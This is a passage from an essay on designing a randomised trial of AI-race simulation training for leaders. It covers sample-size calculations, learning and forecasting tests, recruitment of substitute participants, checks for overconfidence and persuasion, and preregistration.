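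Leaders should be randomly assigned to a simulation or a comparison session only after they have agreed to attend. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention and invited about half of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. Only 37.9 per cent of those invited came. At that attendance rate, the average difference between the groups shrinks to about 38 per cent of what it would be if everyone came, and a trial needs about seven times as many people to detect it. Organisers of an AI trial could instead ask leaders to commit to an afternoon on AI competition, and tell them only on arrival which session they will have.

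### What counts as learning

The main test should use accumulation and delay problems from a setting outside AI. Suppose a court closes 400 cases a month. It received 500 new cases this month, and that number will fall by 10 every month. When will the backlog be largest? The backlog will grow until new cases fall to 400, ten months from now, but someone who expects it to follow the number of new cases will say it is already shrinking. A delay question could ask how much the backlog will grow before judges appointed today start work in six months. The answer is 390 cases (90 + 80 + 70 + 60 + 50 + 40).

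Participants should also make forecasts that evaluators can score, such as the probability that a named company will release a new model within three months. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

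Participants should then make choices in a new AI scenario, preferably written by people who had no part in the simulator. Evaluators can check whether participants allow for staff who haven't started yet, or ask how fast incidents are rising. Participants may try to please the organisers, which Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) guarded against in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*. They trained Pakistani deputy ministers to tell good evidence from bad, then asked them to choose between computer labs for schools and deworming pupils. The researchers openly recommended the labs, then showed everyone the results of a randomised trial that favoured deworming. The share of the trained group choosing deworming still rose from 40 to 80 per cent.

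Everyone should take a fresh version of the tests three to six months later. The Pakistani trial had a good delayed test, because the government's training academy examined the officials four to six months after the workshop as part of its normal programme. The officials therefore had little reason to see the exams as part of the experiment. Those who had studied evidence scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and public policy than those who had studied a self-help book.

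A test shouldn't count enjoyment, or leaders saying they are more worried about AI, as learning. For example, a leader who plays the small model with slow-growing code and sees that the backlog stays manageable should, if anything, become less worried about that company.

### How many people?

A rise from 33 to 50 per cent correct, the gain that World Climate's players made on accumulation, is a reasonable starting point. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5 per cent risk of finding one that isn't there. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula:

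people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers in the two groups. With 0.33 and 0.50, the formula gives 128, and a slightly more cautious version gives 131.

That would be enough if everyone learned separately. In sessions, people's scores resemble those of others in the same room, so ten players provide less information than ten strangers. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between sessions. The correction is:

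design effect = 1 + (players per session − 1) × intraclass correlation

With ten players per session and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45. The trial then needs about 190 people, or 19 sessions, per group. That is 38 sessions for two groups and 57 for all three. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | People per group | Sessions for two groups | Sessions for three groups |
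|---|---|---|---|
| 33% against 50% correct, correlation of 0.05 | 190 | 38 | 57 |
| Correlation of 0.01 | 143 | 30 | 45 |
| Correlation of 0.10 | 249 | 50 | 75 |
| 90% chance of detecting the difference | 254 | 52 | 78 |
| A fifth of participants miss the retest | 238 | 48 | 72 |
| The other group gets 42% correct, not 33% | about 880 | 178 | 267 |

Numbers like 38 and 57 are feasible. Intelligence Rising's facilitators had run 43 games by mid-2024, and RAND says it has run hundreds. These organizers have therefore already spent most of what a decent trial would cost on sessions with no comparison group.

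World Climate had no comparison group, so we don't know how much a good lecture alone would do. If it takes people to 42 per cent, as in the last row, a trial of 38 sessions would probably miss the simulator's advantage. Naqvi and colleagues report that differences between two active teaching methods are usually small, often 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, and that many studies are far too small to detect them reliably. In one review of their field, the median study had 25 participants.

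Asking each person a dozen questions would give evaluators more information than asking a single question scored right or wrong. Testing people beforehand would also remove much of the variation between them. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, comparing gains instead of final scores cuts the number of people needed by about 40 per cent. Even so, a first trial might only show that the simulator's advantage over a lecture lies somewhere between slightly negative and fairly large.

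A trial of 38 sessions would probably also need a statistical correction. According to *Guidelines for the content of statistical analysis plans in clinical trials*, researchers with fewer than about 40 groups usually have to apply one, or they will misjudge how precise their results are.

### Finding enough leaders

There are not 190 heads of leading AI companies, let alone 570, so most participants would have to be substitutes.

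Tests with students can show whether the simulator teaches accumulation at all, and students are the right people to find its bugs, but researchers would need to test leaders to learn whether someone with thirty years of authority will accept correction from software.

Officials on career courses are much closer to the target group, and researchers can reach them in large numbers. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 countries at four institutions, including the US National War College. The colleges made his survey part of the curriculum and participants got private feedback on their errors, so more than 90 per cent took part in most cohorts. A trial of AI simulations at the same colleges could show whether the training works on experienced officials, some of whom will later advise ministers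 or become senior commanders.

The Pakistani "deputy ministers" were less senior than their title suggests. They had recently passed a competitive entrance exam and were just starting their careers. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) call them junior ministers in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, their entry in the public register of trials. The trial shows that the effects of training can last for months in people who will hold power, but it is weaker evidence about those who already do.

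Principals often send staff to exercises in their place. Training the staff is worthwhile because they write the papers that principals read, but their scores don't show how the principals would do. In Brazil, the talk changed the beliefs of the mayors' tax officials as well as those of the mayors. Nobody has tested whether lessons pass as easily from an adviser up to a minister. A trial should at least record who was invited and who came, and never count a deputy's answers as the principal's.

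Real chief executives and ministers could take part in a few extra sessions. With 20 or 30 of them, evaluators couldn't estimate an average effect precisely, but they could see whether the leaders' first scores fall in the same range as those of senior officials, and whether both groups make the same mistakes. If the leaders do much better or worse, the results from substitutes deserve less trust.

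Leaders' lack of time is an obstacle, but perhaps one that researchers can overcome. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US Army got 14 senior cybersecurity executives, from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to spend half a day at the Pentagon on an AI exercise. Researchers can also go where leaders already are, as the Brazilian team did. The retest may be harder to arrange than the initial session, so it should take 20 minutes and work on a phone.

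Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because test questions can cover unclassified topics such as court backlogs. Leaders will still want to hide bad scores, so evaluators can give each person a code number, return individual results privately and publish only group averages.

### No second AI race to compare

The researchers in the Brazilian study measured real decisions by asking local officials, 15 to 24 months after the talk, whether their municipality was sending reminder letters. Attending the talk had raised the share by 10 percentage points, from 32 per cent. They could measure this effect because more than a thousand mayors faced the same cheap, simple choice. The AI race involves only a handful of companies and happens once, so nobody can observe how it would have gone if half of the leaders hadn't played the simulation.

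Evaluators might still be able to observe smaller real actions. In another trial with Pakistani junior ministers, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *Altruism in governance*, found that training in the usefulness of empathy doubled blood donations, but only when blood banks asked for the official's exact blood type. Evaluators of an AI simulator could check whether participants' organisations start to write down forecasts before major decisions, or to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. These changes would show that leaders used the lesson, but not that it made the world safer.

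### Testing for harm

Overconfidence is the most likely harm and the easiest to measure. Before and after the training, evaluators can ask participants how many test questions they think they answered correctly, and compare this with the true number. If participants overestimate their scores by more after the training, it has done harm even if their scores rose.

The officials in Friedman's study were overconfident. When they said that a statement had a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.291 to 0.274, almost entirely by making people more cautious. That is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to everything. Each person took the survey only once, so the improvement may have faded by the next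 day. A simulator could easily include the same two-minute reading.

Courses can raise confidence much more than knowledge. *Evaluation Academy* (2025), a report by the UK government's Evaluation Task Force, covers a five-day course that prepared civil servants to teach colleagues how to evaluate policies. Of 118 people, 63 got places in July and the rest had to wait until November. The course raised confidence in teaching by 0.92 standard deviations and scores on a knowledge test by 0.22, but the second increase was not statistically significant. This wasn't a failure, because the course aimed to build confidence and the participants already knew a good deal, but the same result would be alarming in a course for people who decide when to release AI systems.

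The simulation may also make players more willing to race. To test for this, participants could decide, before and after the session, how many weeks to test a model and whether to accept a slowdown that inspectors can verify. The scenarios should include one in which moving fast is sensible, since racing is harmful only when the evidence is against it.

A trial big enough to detect the benefit may be too small to detect this harm. Suppose the simulator raises the share of players who cut testing without good reason from 30 to 40 per cent. A trial with 190 people in each group would miss that increase about six times in ten. Evaluators should therefore report the largest increase their data can't rule out, not just that they found no significant harm.

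Players may also absorb the designers' politics. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in an exercise that follows the *AI 2027* forecast. The change may have improved his thinking, but a vivid game can change a player's mind whether or not its forecast is right.

To separate persuasion from learning, evaluators could write down the designers' policy views in advance and give two groups versions of the simulator with different assumptions about, say, how quickly rivals catch up. If each group's policy views simply shift towards those its version favours, the simulator is persuading people. Players who have learned something should be able to name the assumption that produced their result and say what evidence would change their minds.

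### Fixing the rules in advance

With four kinds of outcome, two comparisons and two test dates, the trial produces 16 results. If the simulator had no effect and the results were independent, there would be a 56 per cent chance that at least one looked significant at the 5 per cent level (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The results would be correlated, so the true figure is lower, but there would still be a good chance of a false positive that the designer could publicise as a success.

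Researchers can limit this by preregistering the trial, which means publishing the main outcome, the number of participants and the method of analysis before collecting any results. The main outcome should probably be how the simulator group scores against the lecture group on unfamiliar accumulation problems at the retest. That is the hardest test for the simulator to pass, and the most useful one for somebody deciding whether to pay for it.

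The researchers registered the Pakistani trials in December 2022, more than a year after writing up the first trial's results, so the register entry can't show what they had planned. The UK team published a plan naming knowledge as a secondary outcome before the course began, so readers can be fairly sure that the team didn't demote knowledge after seeing a disappointing result.

The UK task force also designed the course, taught on it and marked the results. It reported openly that the result for knowledge was weak, and that the trained group took the final test under exam conditions while the others took it online at their convenience. An AI company or a think tank with a position on regulation would be more tempted to make its results look good. Outside evaluators should write the test, keep the questions secret from the course designers, assign people to groups by lottery, mark the answers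 without knowing who was in which group, and have a contract that lets them publish whatever they find.
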